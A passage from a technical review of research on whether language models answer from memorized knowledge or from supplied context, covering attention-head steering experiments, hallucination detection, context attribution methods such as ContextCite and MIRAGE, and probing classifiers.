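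Moving the model toward remembered answers was much harder. Amplifying the memory head or reversing a head that favored the prompt raised their share by only about 6 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough because feed-forward layers also store facts.

The name "memory head" is also too broad, because this head handles capitals and isn't a general switch between memory and context. The tokens it promoted most strongly were largely geographical. When the researchers applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a set of questions about many subjects, including which company makes a product, both remembered and planted answers became less common, and more replies matched neither.

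Jin and colleagues went further by removing groups of heads in eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights. To find one head's influence, they ran a prompt normally and then again with a placeholder instead of the planted capital. In a third run, they used the original prompt but took the tested head's output from the second run and every other head's output from the first. They measured how much this changed the result. They then set the outputs of the heads that most favored the unwanted source to zero.

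On questions about capitals, removing one set of attention heads raised the average share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing a different set raised the average share of planted answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Steering toward memory worked far better than in Yu's experiment, perhaps because it involved more heads.

Jin and colleagues selected all these heads using questions about capitals, then tested them on other facts. With the heads removed, Llama 2 7B gave the remembered answer to 90.5% of questions about continents, up from 30.9%. For GPT-2 XL the share rose only from 41.5% to 53.1%. The researchers call the heads universal, which fits the Llama result better than the GPT-2 XL result. They acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that they hadn't tested how removing the heads affects a model's other abilities.

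### Heads that switch roles

Jin and colleagues suggested that memory heads and context heads may play mutually exclusive roles. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this by varying the type of contradiction. They gave the small model Gemma-2b either a one-line false statement about a capital or a fluent paragraph arguing for the same claim. They then removed one head at a time and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

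The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the planted answer with the one-line statement.

| Head removed (layer, head) | 8, 0 | 15, 6 | 9, 3 | 13, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer, one line | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Planted answer, paragraph | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Remembered answer, one line | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Remembered answer, paragraph | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

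With the paragraph, removing two of the four heads had the opposite effect and helped the remembered answer. Li and colleagues describe this as context heads becoming memory heads. In Jin's usage, memory heads became context heads, since removing a memory head should help the planted answer. The reversal is the same under either label. Four heads in one small model are a narrow basis for a general claim, but they were the most influential ones, so a stable division between memory and context heads should have appeared there first.

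Li and colleagues found that removing too many heads at once could undo part of the gain from removing a few. They chose heads whose individual removal made the remembered answer more likely, and removed them while the model was given the fluent paragraph. The probability of the remembered answer rose from 0.03 in the unaltered model to 0.12 without the best head and 0.24 without the best three, but fell to 0.14 without the best ten.

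The additive running state explains how this can happen. A head in layer 13 reads a state that earlier layers have already changed, so removing a head in layer 8 also changes the input to the head in layer 13. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer of two layers and one head per layer that has learned two tasks. One task is to recall the fact that goes with a subject, and the other is to repeat whatever followed a trigger word earlier in the text. They show that the second head can do both. When a prompt triggers both tasks, the toy model recalls the fact if

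exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and otherwise copies. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the text it could copy and to the subject, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly each pushes its own answer toward the output. Removing the first head stops the copying and turns the second head into a recaller. Someone who had labeled both as context heads and removed both would also lose the recall they wanted. In a simplified version of this model, Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce such a dual-purpose head, so it need not be an oddity of Gemma.

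Li and colleagues' own steering method avoids some of the interference by running the model twice. It uses only heads that help or do no harm under every type of conflict. The first run saves those heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them, so earlier changes don't distort them. Averaged over six types of fact, the unaltered Gemma gave the remembered answer for 0.2% of prompts with a fluent false paragraph. Jin's method raised this to 42.4%, and the two-run method raised it to 73.4%. Jin's method also lowered Gemma's accuracy from 78.1% to 61.2% on questions without any false statement, which partly answers the question Jin's team had left open. It lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy by only about 2 points.

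Without steering, Llama 2 7B named the real capital for 95.5% of prompts when Jin's team used a document instead of a bare sentence, but for none when Li's team used a fluent paragraph. The texts or prompts must have differed a great deal to produce such different results, so a head labeled on one set might well behave differently on the other.

### Separate routes that coexist

Even if individual heads change roles, the two kinds of information may still travel separately within a given prompt. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* trained a classifier to detect whether a token's state carries information about a given named entity, and used it to follow entities through the layers. It found that contextual and parametric knowledge move between tokens through distinct sets of attention heads, and that pieces of knowledge compete for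 attention only with others of the same kind. When the sources disagreed, both answers remained detectable across layers. Information they agreed on built up gradually, and the amount determined its influence on the output.

This seems to conflict with Li's results, but the methods measure different things. A classifier detects what information a head carries, while removing the head shows how the answer changes without it, including through any changes in later layers. A head could carry mostly contextual information and still affect recall in later layers. The routes might also be separate within each prompt but use different heads from one prompt to the next. Neither study shows which explanation is right.

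The evidence on overlap is more mixed. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence with a country's correct capital and another with a false one, and the model chose the correct capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention as before showed that the last token now copied the answer from the correct sentence rather than extracting it from the country's name. At this step, the model apparently didn't use the answer it had memorized.

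*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) suggests the opposite. It projected the internal states of three open models onto two learned directions, one for each source, because a single direction represented the different interactions poorly. The states aligned more with the memory direction when the context supported what the model knew, and more with the context direction when the two conflicted. Measuring alignment doesn't test what causes the answer, and the tasks were different from Jin's, but the two results make it hard to say in general whether a model copies or recalls a fact that is available from both sources.

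### Copying heads and over-injection in retrieved answers

Most of these experiments use a one-line statement and a one-word answer. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied longer answers written from retrieved documents. They used RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people had marked whether each one contained anything the documents contradicted or didn't support. True facts from the model's memory can therefore count as hallucinations.

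For each attention head in Llama 2 7B, the external context score measures how similar the final states of the 10% of context tokens with the highest attention weights are, on average, to the state of the token being generated. For each feed-forward block, the parametric knowledge score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities before and after the block's addition, both computed with the logit lens.

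Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had lower context scores in hallucinated responses than in truthful ones. The heads most closely associated with hallucination tended to be copying heads, whose weights make them pass on the tokens they attend to. The correlations were moderate (0.41 and 0.46). Feed-forward blocks in the later layers had higher parametric scores in hallucinated responses. Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that these blocks add too much stored knowledge while the model underuses the documents. Copying heads sometimes missed the relevant text, but more often they attended to it and the model later lost the information.

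The test of the causal claim was to add noise to the copying heads' attention and to amplify the late feed-forward blocks. Both changes made truthful responses less probable, by more than the same changes to other heads and blocks did.

That is reasonable evidence that these components matter, but the two scores are rough proxies for the two sources. An unsupported sentence is by definition less like the documents, which partly explains its lower similarity score. The parametric score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the prediction for any reason, and the block could be processing something that attention has just brought in from a document rather than recalling a fact. In a further comparison, the late blocks added less when the model already knew the truthful answer than when it hallucinated, which is odd if the score measures how much a model draws on what it knows.

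The scores detect hallucinations fairly well. Combined, they gave an AUC of 0.75 for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, meaning that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scored higher than a randomly chosen truthful one about 75% of the time. The best competing method reached 0.73. When Sun, Zang and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late feed-forward blocks while the model was writing, GPT-4o judged the responses more truthful.

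### Why the output has no unique split

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) shows how contributions from different attention heads add up during ordinary recall. When a model completes a sentence about which sport a person plays, some heads promote facts about the person, others promote many sports, and others do both. The correct sport scores highest because several of these contributions add to it. When the context also contains the answer, it adds another contribution to the same word. Even a complete record of these additions would not determine what percentage of the answer came from memory and what percentage came from the context.

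Suppose a model is about to write "two" in a sentence about the engines of the Boeing 717. The number is in the supplied text, and the model also learned it in training. Without either source, the probability of "two" is 0.50. Each source adds 2 to the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The probability and log-odds values are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any model that turns sums into probabilities.

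At even odds, the log-odds are 0. If one source adds 2, the probability rises to 0.88, and if the other adds another 2, it rises to 0.98. Together they raise the probability by 0.48, which can be divided between them in several ways.

| Way of counting | Credit to context | Credit to memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the context, then memory | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Add memory, then the context | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
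| Test each source alone | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Remove each source from the full model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Whichever source is added first raises the probability by 0.38, from 0.50 to 0.88. The other then adds only 0.10, because a probability of 0.88 has little room left to rise. Testing each source alone and summing the gains gives 0.76, which is more than the total gain of 0.48. Removing each source in turn and summing the drops gives 0.20, which leaves more than half of the total gain unassigned.

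The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors can be added. It treats the two sources equally and its shares add up to the total, so it is a sensible convention. But the network doesn't add the context and memory in either order, so 0.24 is not a quantity a researcher could find inside it.

One could avoid the problem in this example by dividing the log-odds instead. Each source adds 2 in either order, so each gets half. But choosing log-odds over probability affects the split when the contributions are unequal. If the context adds 3 and memory adds 1, the context gets 75% of the log-odds. Its share of the probability gain is 94% if it is counted first, 52% if it is counted second, and 73% under the Shapley value.

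Dividing the log-odds also assumes that each source's contribution doesn't depend on the other source. Jin's experiment with the correct sentence suggests that it can, because GPT-2 XL copied the answer instead of recalling it. Suppose either source alone adds 2, but both together also add only 2 because copying replaces recall. Then the first source counted gets all the credit, even in log-odds, and removing either one changes nothing. A researcher who removed the document would see the same answer with the same probability and might conclude that the document had no influence, even though the model had been copying from it.

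### From small open models to current ones

The experiments on attention heads cover models with up to 13 billion weights. Fouilhé and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion, a limit they set for practical reasons, and their method needs access to a model's token probabilities. None of these studies includes a commercial model such as GPT-5.2 or Claude.

The additive running state is part of the transformer design, so it almost certainly applies to large open models and probably to the commercial ones. The late separation of competing answers also has fairly broad support, since it appeared in all the model families that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. Findings about particular heads generalize much less well. Yu's memory head was in layer 15 of Pythia 1.4B, layer 17 of Pythia 2.8B and layer 35 of GPT-2 XL. Li found that even within one model, a head's role can change with the passage.

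Steering also works less well outside artificial tests. *Where Knowledge Collides* copied the output of one attention layer from a model trained on consistent facts into one trained on contradictory facts, and counted how often this changed the answer. In Qwen3-4B, copying the most effective layer changed the answer in 58.6% of cases with invented biographies and 27.4% with real facts that change over time or are in dispute. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 61.9% and 42.5%. The paper found no single circuit that handles such conflicts.

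Current models also often write out their reasoning before they answer, a case that none of the head experiments covered. If a model writes "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" in its reasoning, attention heads can copy from that sentence just as they copy from a document. Inside the network, the final "Warsaw" would then look like information from the context, although the fact came from the model's weights a few sentences earlier.

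## What context attribution measures and what it misses

Context attribution scores supplied passages for their influence on an answer. Most methods delete passages from the context and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. They need only the model's token probabilities, so they are easier to apply than tracing an answer through attention heads, which requires the model's weights and a new investigation for each model. But these methods can't delete what the model memorized in training. If a passage gives the Boeing 717's seat count and the model also memorized that figure, the answer stays likely without the passage. The passage then gets a low score even if the model used it.

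### Support and cause

Researchers use "attribution" to mean two things. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies what caused the model to produce it. Context attribution looks for causes only in the supplied text, so it misses any in the training data.

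Corroborative and contributive attribution can disagree when a model misreads a document. In the paper introducing the ContextCite attribution method, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B the Wikipedia article on Antarctica's climate and asked about the weather there in January. The model replied that the January temperature at McMurdo Station ranges from −26 °C to −3 °C. According to the article, −26 °C is the station's mean for August and −3 °C is its mean for January. No sentence in the article supports the model's claim, so corroborative attribution should find nothing, while contributive attribution should find the McMurdo sentence that the model misread. ContextCite gave nearly all the weight to that sentence and one about the Antarctic Peninsula, which the model also used in its reply.

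A reader can work out what went wrong from the McMurdo sentence, but not from a missing citation. The citations that models write into their own answers are mostly meant to corroborate claims, and researchers usually evaluate them by whether the cited text supports the claim.

### Deleting one passage at a time

The simplest contributive method is leave-one-out scoring:

score of passage i = ln P(answer | all passages) − ln P(answer | all passages except i)

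The software feeds in the original answer after the shortened context, rather than generating a new one, and multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives each successive token. Scores are in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. A passage scores 0 if deleting it doesn't change the answer's probability, 0.69 if deleting it halves that probability, and below 0 if deleting it makes the answer more likely.

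To score one sentence of a longer answer, the software keeps the earlier sentences in the input and calculates the probability of that sentence alone. This can hide a passage's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a reply that someone was born in 1990 and is 34 years old, based on a document that mentions the birth year. The age follows from the birth year, which stays in the input, so deleting the document may barely change the age's probability.

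Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Suppose the context says that John lives in Boston, that Charlie lives in New York, and that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John instead.

The other drawback of leave-one-out scoring is that it needs an additional run of the model for each passage. Researchers often score single sentences, and the Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a set of questions used to test these methods, had 166 sentences on average and as many as 872.

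### ContextCite

ContextCite replaces the separate deletions with a much smaller number of random ones. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make 32 shortened versions of the context, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Run the model on each version and record the probability p of the original answer.
4. Convert each probability into its logit, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes it awkward to predict with a linear formula, and the logit has no such limits.
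5. Fit the formula below, where vᵢ is 1 if a version includes sentence i and 0 if it doesn't.
6. Report the weights w as the scores.

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes their total size and so sets most of them to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on few sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time from Natural Questions articles, 95% of the statements they checked had at most six sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. For summaries of news articles, the limit was 11 sentences. The number of runs ContextCite needs grows in proportion to the number of influential sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences, which is why 32 runs were enough for the 98 sentences on Antarctica.

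In tests on three benchmarks with two small models, ContextCite predicted the effects of deleting text at least as well as leave-one-out scoring and methods based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning.

When a prompt injection had taken over a model's answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is about the most favorable case for a method that works by deleting parts of the context, because the attacker's instruction appears only there and nothing in the weights would lead the model to the same answer without it.

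### Faster and finer variants

Several later methods reduce the number of runs. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores by reusing stored calculations, scoring groups of passages before individual ones, and using a smaller model in place of the large one. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and continues only with the highest-scoring parts.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the leave-one-out scores using a number of runs that doesn't depend on the context's length. They give each passage a setting that gradually removes it from the model's attention, calculate how the answer's probability responds to random combinations of small changes in these settings, and extrapolate to full deletion. For a permitted error of ε, the number of runs grows as √(log(1/ε)) ÷ ε, and they prove that no algorithm with the same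 kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes that the higher-order effects of changing the settings shrink quickly, a condition they call stability.

The experiment was a proof of concept with a one-billion-weight model and 12 passages, and the researchers concede that deleting each passage in turn might have been faster. The question was what color a certain coating turns when heated, and only one passage gave the answer. The institute that developed the coating appears to be fictional, so the model couldn't have already known the answer. This makes the scores unusually easy to interpret.

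*Tokengeist* (2026) extends attribution to long conversations, where each step of an AI agent builds on earlier ones. It traces a statement to an earlier turn, then traces that turn to its own sources, and so on. This addresses the problem of the birth year and the age. The recursive procedure raised the recall of true sources from 41.6 to 85.7 with ContextCite as the scoring method and Qwen2.5-7B as the model. It takes considerable computation, since each ContextCite call ran the model 64 times, compared with once for methods that read attention weights.

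*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores individual tokens, which helps when a reader wants the source of a single name or number. For each token in the answer, the method searches the context for places where the same token follows similar text, judging similarity by the text's internal representations. It then uses the Shapley value to divide credit among the nearest matches. It doesn't rerun the model on shortened contexts. A high score means that the context contains the same token after similar text, which seems closer to showing that the context supports the token than that it caused the model to produce it.

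The faster leave-one-out methods all estimate how the answer changes when text is removed from the context. Even a perfect estimate would measure only that change.

### One passage, two scores

The leave-one-out score depends on what the model already knows. Suppose a passage says that a single-class Boeing 717 has 117 seats, and a model answers "117" with a probability of 0.97. If the model never learned the figure, deleting the passage might lower the probability to 0.01, giving a score of ln(0.97 ÷ 0.01), or 4.57 nats. If the model remembers the figure, the probability might only fall to 0.80, giving a score of ln(0.97 ÷ 0.80), or 0.19 nats.

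The passage supports the answer equally well whether or not the model has memorized the fact, but its attribution score is about 24 times higher when the model hasn't. Passages can also score close to zero for other reasons.

| Passage | Probability with it | Probability without it | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer, which the model doesn't know | 0.97 | 0.01 | 4.57 |
| Gives the answer, which the model remembers | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
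| Gives the answer, which another passage repeats | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Describes the aircraft's paint | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

The remembered passage's score still differs slightly from the last two. If the model were sure enough of the figure to give it a probability of 0.96 without the passage, the score would fall to 0.01, the same as the repeated passage's.

ContextCite handles repetition better than leave-one-out scoring. Suppose two passages give a figure the model doesn't know, and either passage alone raises the figure's probability from 0.01 to 0.97. Deleting only one changes nothing, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero. ContextCite scores passages using random versions of the context, some of which omit both. Having the figure in the context raises the logit by 8.07, and ContextCite would give each passage about half of that, ignoring sampling error and the LASSO penalty.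 Each passage's score shrinks quickly as copies are added, because fewer random versions omit them all. With five copies, each would get about 0.50. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise expect their linear formula to work less well when many sources contain the same information.

When the model remembers the figure, its memory acts like an extra copy of the passage that is never deleted, so random deletion doesn't help. On ContextCite's logit scale, the passage would get 2.09 instead of 8.07, a ratio of about 4 rather than 24. The choice of scale therefore changes the result, as it changed the division of credit between context and memory in the example with two engines.

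The constant b in ContextCite's formula does relate to memory. It is the predicted logit when no passages remain, so in this example it would be about −4.60 if the model doesn't know the figure and 1.39 if it does. The published algorithm calculates b but returns only the weights. Reporting b would at least let readers know that low scores might be due to memory. It would not show that the model answered from memory, because a model that can answer without the passage may still have used it.

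### Adding knowledge to a model and scoring again

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested the effect of memory by giving models new knowledge. They further trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, each on a collection of cybersecurity texts, using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Without any documents, Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and that of Qwen3 8B rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

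The researchers then put together a context for each of 1,987 questions. GPT-4o scored candidate passages for relevance, and the researchers kept the best three from the texts in the additional training and the best three from a related collection that they had held out. They shuffled the six passages and had GPT-4o join them into one fluent document, with markers showing where each passage began.

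One study ran ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on models before and after additional training. The reasoning was that a passage that contributes to an answer should keep its rank even after the model has learned the same information. The study compared the two rankings using rank-biased overlap, which here gives half the weight to whether the rankings have the same top passage, a quarter to how much their top two passages overlap, and so on. Identical rankings score close to 1.

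| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The agreement is poor. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.31 on this measure, so the lowest results are barely better than chance. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also generally gave lower scores after the additional training, as in the seat-count example. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, presumably because it compares internal representations and doesn't measure how likely the answer is without a passage.

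Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could show if the information in each passage was in the model's weights or only in its context. They kept only questions that a model, without documents, answered incorrectly before the additional training and correctly after it. They then used each method to label every passage as "in-weight" (from the training texts) or "in-context" (from the held-out ones).

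None of the four methods produces such labels, so the researchers wrote rules to convert the scores into them. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as in-context if it received at least an equal share of the total positive score, or one sixth when there are six passages. The rule for ContextCite and TracLLM also used p, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the model recovers the answer without documents. In effect, a passage counted as in-context if its score was positive and at least p ÷ (1 + p) of the highest score. When p is 0.80, the cutoff is 44% of the highest score.

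The labels were right about half the time. Guessing would do as well, because the two kinds of passage were equally common. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama. Changing the cutoffs didn't help on the two 8-billion-parameter models where this was tested.

### What the labels record

The labels in this test show whether Trinh and colleagues included a text in the additional training, but not whether the model answered using what it had learned from that text or by reading the passage in the context. A passage from the training texts can also have little to do with the answer.

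A deeper problem with the labeling test is that it includes only questions the model can answer without any documents. Deleting any of the six passages, including the three held-out ones, should therefore make little difference. A method that measured the effect of deletion perfectly would give both kinds of passage similarly low scores, and labels based on those scores would be right about half the time. The result is convincing evidence for the paper's claim that deletion scores can't be converted into source labels, but much weaker evidence that the methods measure the effect of deletion badly.

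The researchers also say this test's questions and answers came from the training set. If the models trained on the question-and-answer pairs themselves, they could have memorized the answers without learning the facts in the passages. That might help explain how Qwen3 8B reached 96.8%.

Some of the disagreement between the rankings may have nothing to do with the added knowledge. Any additional training changes a model somewhat, and because ContextCite's deletions are random, it may produce different rankings even when run twice on the same model. A control model trained on unrelated texts would show how much disagreement these effects cause, but the study doesn't report one.

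LoRA may not store facts the way ordinary training does. A model that makes several passes over a narrow collection might retain its contents more firmly than facts it saw in a huge general corpus. Trinh and colleagues recommend testing other kinds of additional training, and chose this approach because developers of open models rarely publish their training data. Researchers could repeat the experiment with facts from the original training by using models with public corpora, such as the nanochat family that Gu and colleagues used.

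Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid the labeling problem by testing how a model responds when the documents change. They replace a value in the answer, such as a year, with a false one everywhere it appears in the retrieved passages, then ask the question again. They classify the claim as coming from memory if the model repeats the original value, and from the passages if it gives the false one. Three human annotators judged a sample of 120 answers, and their majority vote matched these classifications in 82.8% of cases.

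Across six models with 0.5 to 14.8 billion weights, leave-one-out scores separated the two kinds of claim with an AUC of 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance. This is only slightly better than the labeling test. It is also disappointing because the memorized value contradicts the passages, which should make the claims relatively easy to separate. Repetition may be part of the reason. If several of the five passages contain the false value, deleting any one would have little effect on an answer that came from them.

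### Whether a low score is an error

Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated that a passage could support a statement and still score low. They call this "unintuitive" but treat it as a consequence of measuring contribution. They reason that if a model already knows something and doesn't rely on the context, the method shouldn't identify a source in it. By this argument, 0.19 is the right score for the remembered seat count because deleting the passage makes little difference.

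Deletion methods are good at predicting how removing parts of the context affects a model's answer. When Trinh and colleagues deleted random parts of the context from five sets of questions and articles, ContextCite's predictions of the effects had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.97 with the actual ones. They object, correctly, that this kind of test favors methods that themselves work by deletion. A method could also do well on it while giving low scores to every passage that supports a fact the model remembers. But the test does show that the scores reflect the effects of deletion, which is what they are meant to measure.

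Trinh and colleagues distinguish between the contribution of a passage's text and that of the knowledge it carries. They want the contribution of the knowledge to stay the same whether or not the model has also memorized it. This seems wrong for a measure of cause, because a model that has learned a fact may depend less on the passage, and its score should change accordingly. A constant score makes more sense for the corroborative question of whether the passage supports the answer.

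The defense works for a developer who wants to know which passages could be removed without changing an answer, but not for people who treat the score as a measure of evidence. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, a documentation passage states that df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. If the model has already memorized this, the passage may score low, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would remove the text that a reader needs to check the answer. They raise a similar concern about SelfCite, a method that trains models to cite using a reward based on the effect of deleting text. This reward could train a model to cite less often where its documents confirm something it has memorized.

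The defense also doesn't justify treating a missing attribution as a sign of memory, although the introduction to *ContextCite* encourages this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to credit no passage when a model draws a statement from its training. That may be true, but the method can also miss a passage the model did use, because repetition or an earlier sentence of the answer can hide that passage's influence.

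A model may also know a fact and rely on the context anyway, as GPT-2 XL apparently did in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. If it can still answer from memory after the deletion, the low score would wrongly suggest that its original answer also came from memory.

### Comparing answers with and without the documents

A popular workaround is to compare the model's predictions with all the documents to its predictions with none. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this token by token with a method called MIRAGE. For each token of a finished answer, the software calculates the model's probabilities for the next token twice, once with the documents and once without them, keeping the preceding part of the answer the same. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

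divergence = Σ P(token with documents) × ln[P(token with documents) ÷ P(token without documents)]

MIRAGE measures how much the documents change the model's predictions at each token of the answer, using a divergence summed over the whole vocabulary. It marks a token as context-sensitive if this divergence is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average. It then finds the token the model would have chosen without the documents and uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, to identify the context words that favored the actual token over this alternative. It cites the documents containing those words. Tokens that aren't context-sensitive get no citation, but they didn't necessarily come from memory.

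Like leave-one-out scoring, the comparison can't distinguish copying from recall when the model has memorized the answer. If the model has not memorized the seat count, and all answers other than 117 count as one token, the divergence is 4.33. If it has, the divergence is 0.13, whether the model copied the figure from the passage or recalled it.

The cutoff is also relative to each answer. Suppose a ten-token answer comes almost entirely from memory, with a divergence of 0.01 for nine tokens and 0.05 for the other. The average is 0.014 and the standard deviation 0.012, so the cutoff is their sum, 0.026, and the token at 0.05 gets a citation although the documents hardly affected it. Now suppose an answer has four tokens, three with a divergence of 3 and one with a divergence of 0. The cutoff is 3.55, so no token gets a citation even though the documents determined most of the answer. Qi and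 colleagues also tried a fixed cutoff, which avoids this problem but requires human-annotated examples to set.

The researchers tested MIRAGE on 1,144 answers in five languages. With the relative cutoff, its best setting agreed with human annotators in 83.4% of cases, almost the same as a separate program that checks whether a document implies the answer (84.2% after machine translation into English). The fixed cutoff raised agreement to 86.7%. But the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so these figures show how well a contributive method reproduces corroborative labels, not whether it found the documents the model used. The evaluation of longer answers has the same limitation because its standard was a program that checks for support.

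In one example from Qi and colleagues, a model explaining library alarms wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. A retrieved document said that entering the code stops a siren that has already gone off. The model's own citation and the checking program both pointed to this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. The researchers consider MIRAGE correct because the document doesn't support the sentence. But the model may have misread the document, as Llama misread the McMurdo temperatures, and in that case a contributive method should have cited it.

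Tokens can also be insensitive to the documents for reasons unrelated to remembered facts. Grammar determines many tokens. Others follow from what the model has already written, as when BART finished a Hemingway title given only its opening. A model could also invent the same false detail with or without the documents.

Sensitivity is also ambiguous, because a document can change an answer without containing it. If a passage only helps the model recall a fact, as the lead-ins did in tests by Calderon and colleagues, the token would appear to come from the context even though the fact came from the weights.

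Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the claims they had classified by swapping values. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the context worked best, particularly at the disputed token, where the average AUC was about 0.79. Averaging over the whole sentence lowered this to between 0.67 and 0.70. The useful signal came mainly from the model's predictions without any documents, and they concluded that the method detects "what the model knew rather than what it *used*".

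## Telling whether an answer came from memory, and from which training text

Some researchers train a classifier on a model's internal states to label an answer as coming from memory or from the context. If the answer came from memory, the label doesn't identify which training text taught the model the fact. Finding that text requires searching the training data, either by estimating how much each text changed the model or by looking for the same words as the answer.

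### Classifiers trained on internal states

A probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside a network as input. Here it takes the model's running state at one token, a list of a few thousand numbers, and labels it "memory" or "context". Most probes are logistic regressions, which multiply each number by a trained weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. The probe doesn't change the model's answer. To train one, researchers need many examples in which they already know the answer's source.

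Knowledge conflicts are a convenient source of such examples. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights a false sentence, such as one making Elvis Presley a citizen of Japan, and had them complete the same sentence about the same person. They labeled the example "context" if the model repeated the false answer and "memory" if it gave its closed-book answer, and they discarded any other reply.

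The probe worked best on the model's state at the last word of the relation phrase (for example, "is a citizen of"), just before the model writes its answer. It reached 87% accuracy for Pythia 1.4B at layer 15, on relation types it had not trained on. Accuracy was about 50% at the first token of the prompt, as expected, because the contradiction had not yet appeared. The results were somewhat unstable because models followed the false sentence so often that the researchers had to drop many "context" examples to balance the two classes. Accuracy varied with which examples they dropped, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

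When memory and the supplied text conflict, however, the answer itself is enough to tell which one it came from. A probe would be more useful when the two agree, but Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover that case. Their probe may also have learned to detect how the model resolves a contradiction, which would be of little help when there is none.

### Examples with only one source available

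Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built training examples without conflicts. They took 20,000 Wikipedia pages, used GPT-4o-mini to pick up to three names from each passage, and tested whether a model could produce each name without reading it. For a passage on the Battle of Evesham, the name might be Henry III. One test was a dialogue in which one speaker can't remember who was king and the other answers, another was a direct question, and the third was the passage cut off just before the name. If the model produced the name in any of the three tests, they counted it as known.

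The next step was to leave the model with a single source:

- For a known name, GPT-4o-mini deleted every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it.
- For an unknown name, the passage kept the name, so the model had to read it. GPT-4o-mini deleted a different name from the passage, because otherwise only the "memory" passages would show signs of editing.

Each passage ended with a cue for the name, and the researchers recorded the model's states while it answered. This gave them 24,336 to 27,244 examples per model for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

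The tests probably don't separate the sources perfectly. A model that fails all three could still have some memory of the name, since a wrong closed-book answer is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. This is less likely because a single success is enough to count a name as known, and because the third test closely resembles the lead-ins Calderon and colleagues used to elicit facts that models couldn't recall directly.

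Brink and colleagues trained three probes. The simplest used only the last layer, the next was a linear probe that learned how much weight to give each layer, and the largest added a small neural network on top. They scored the probes with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines precision, the share of a probe's predictions for a class that are correct, with recall, the share of that class's cases the probe finds. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing on balanced classes scores about 0.5.

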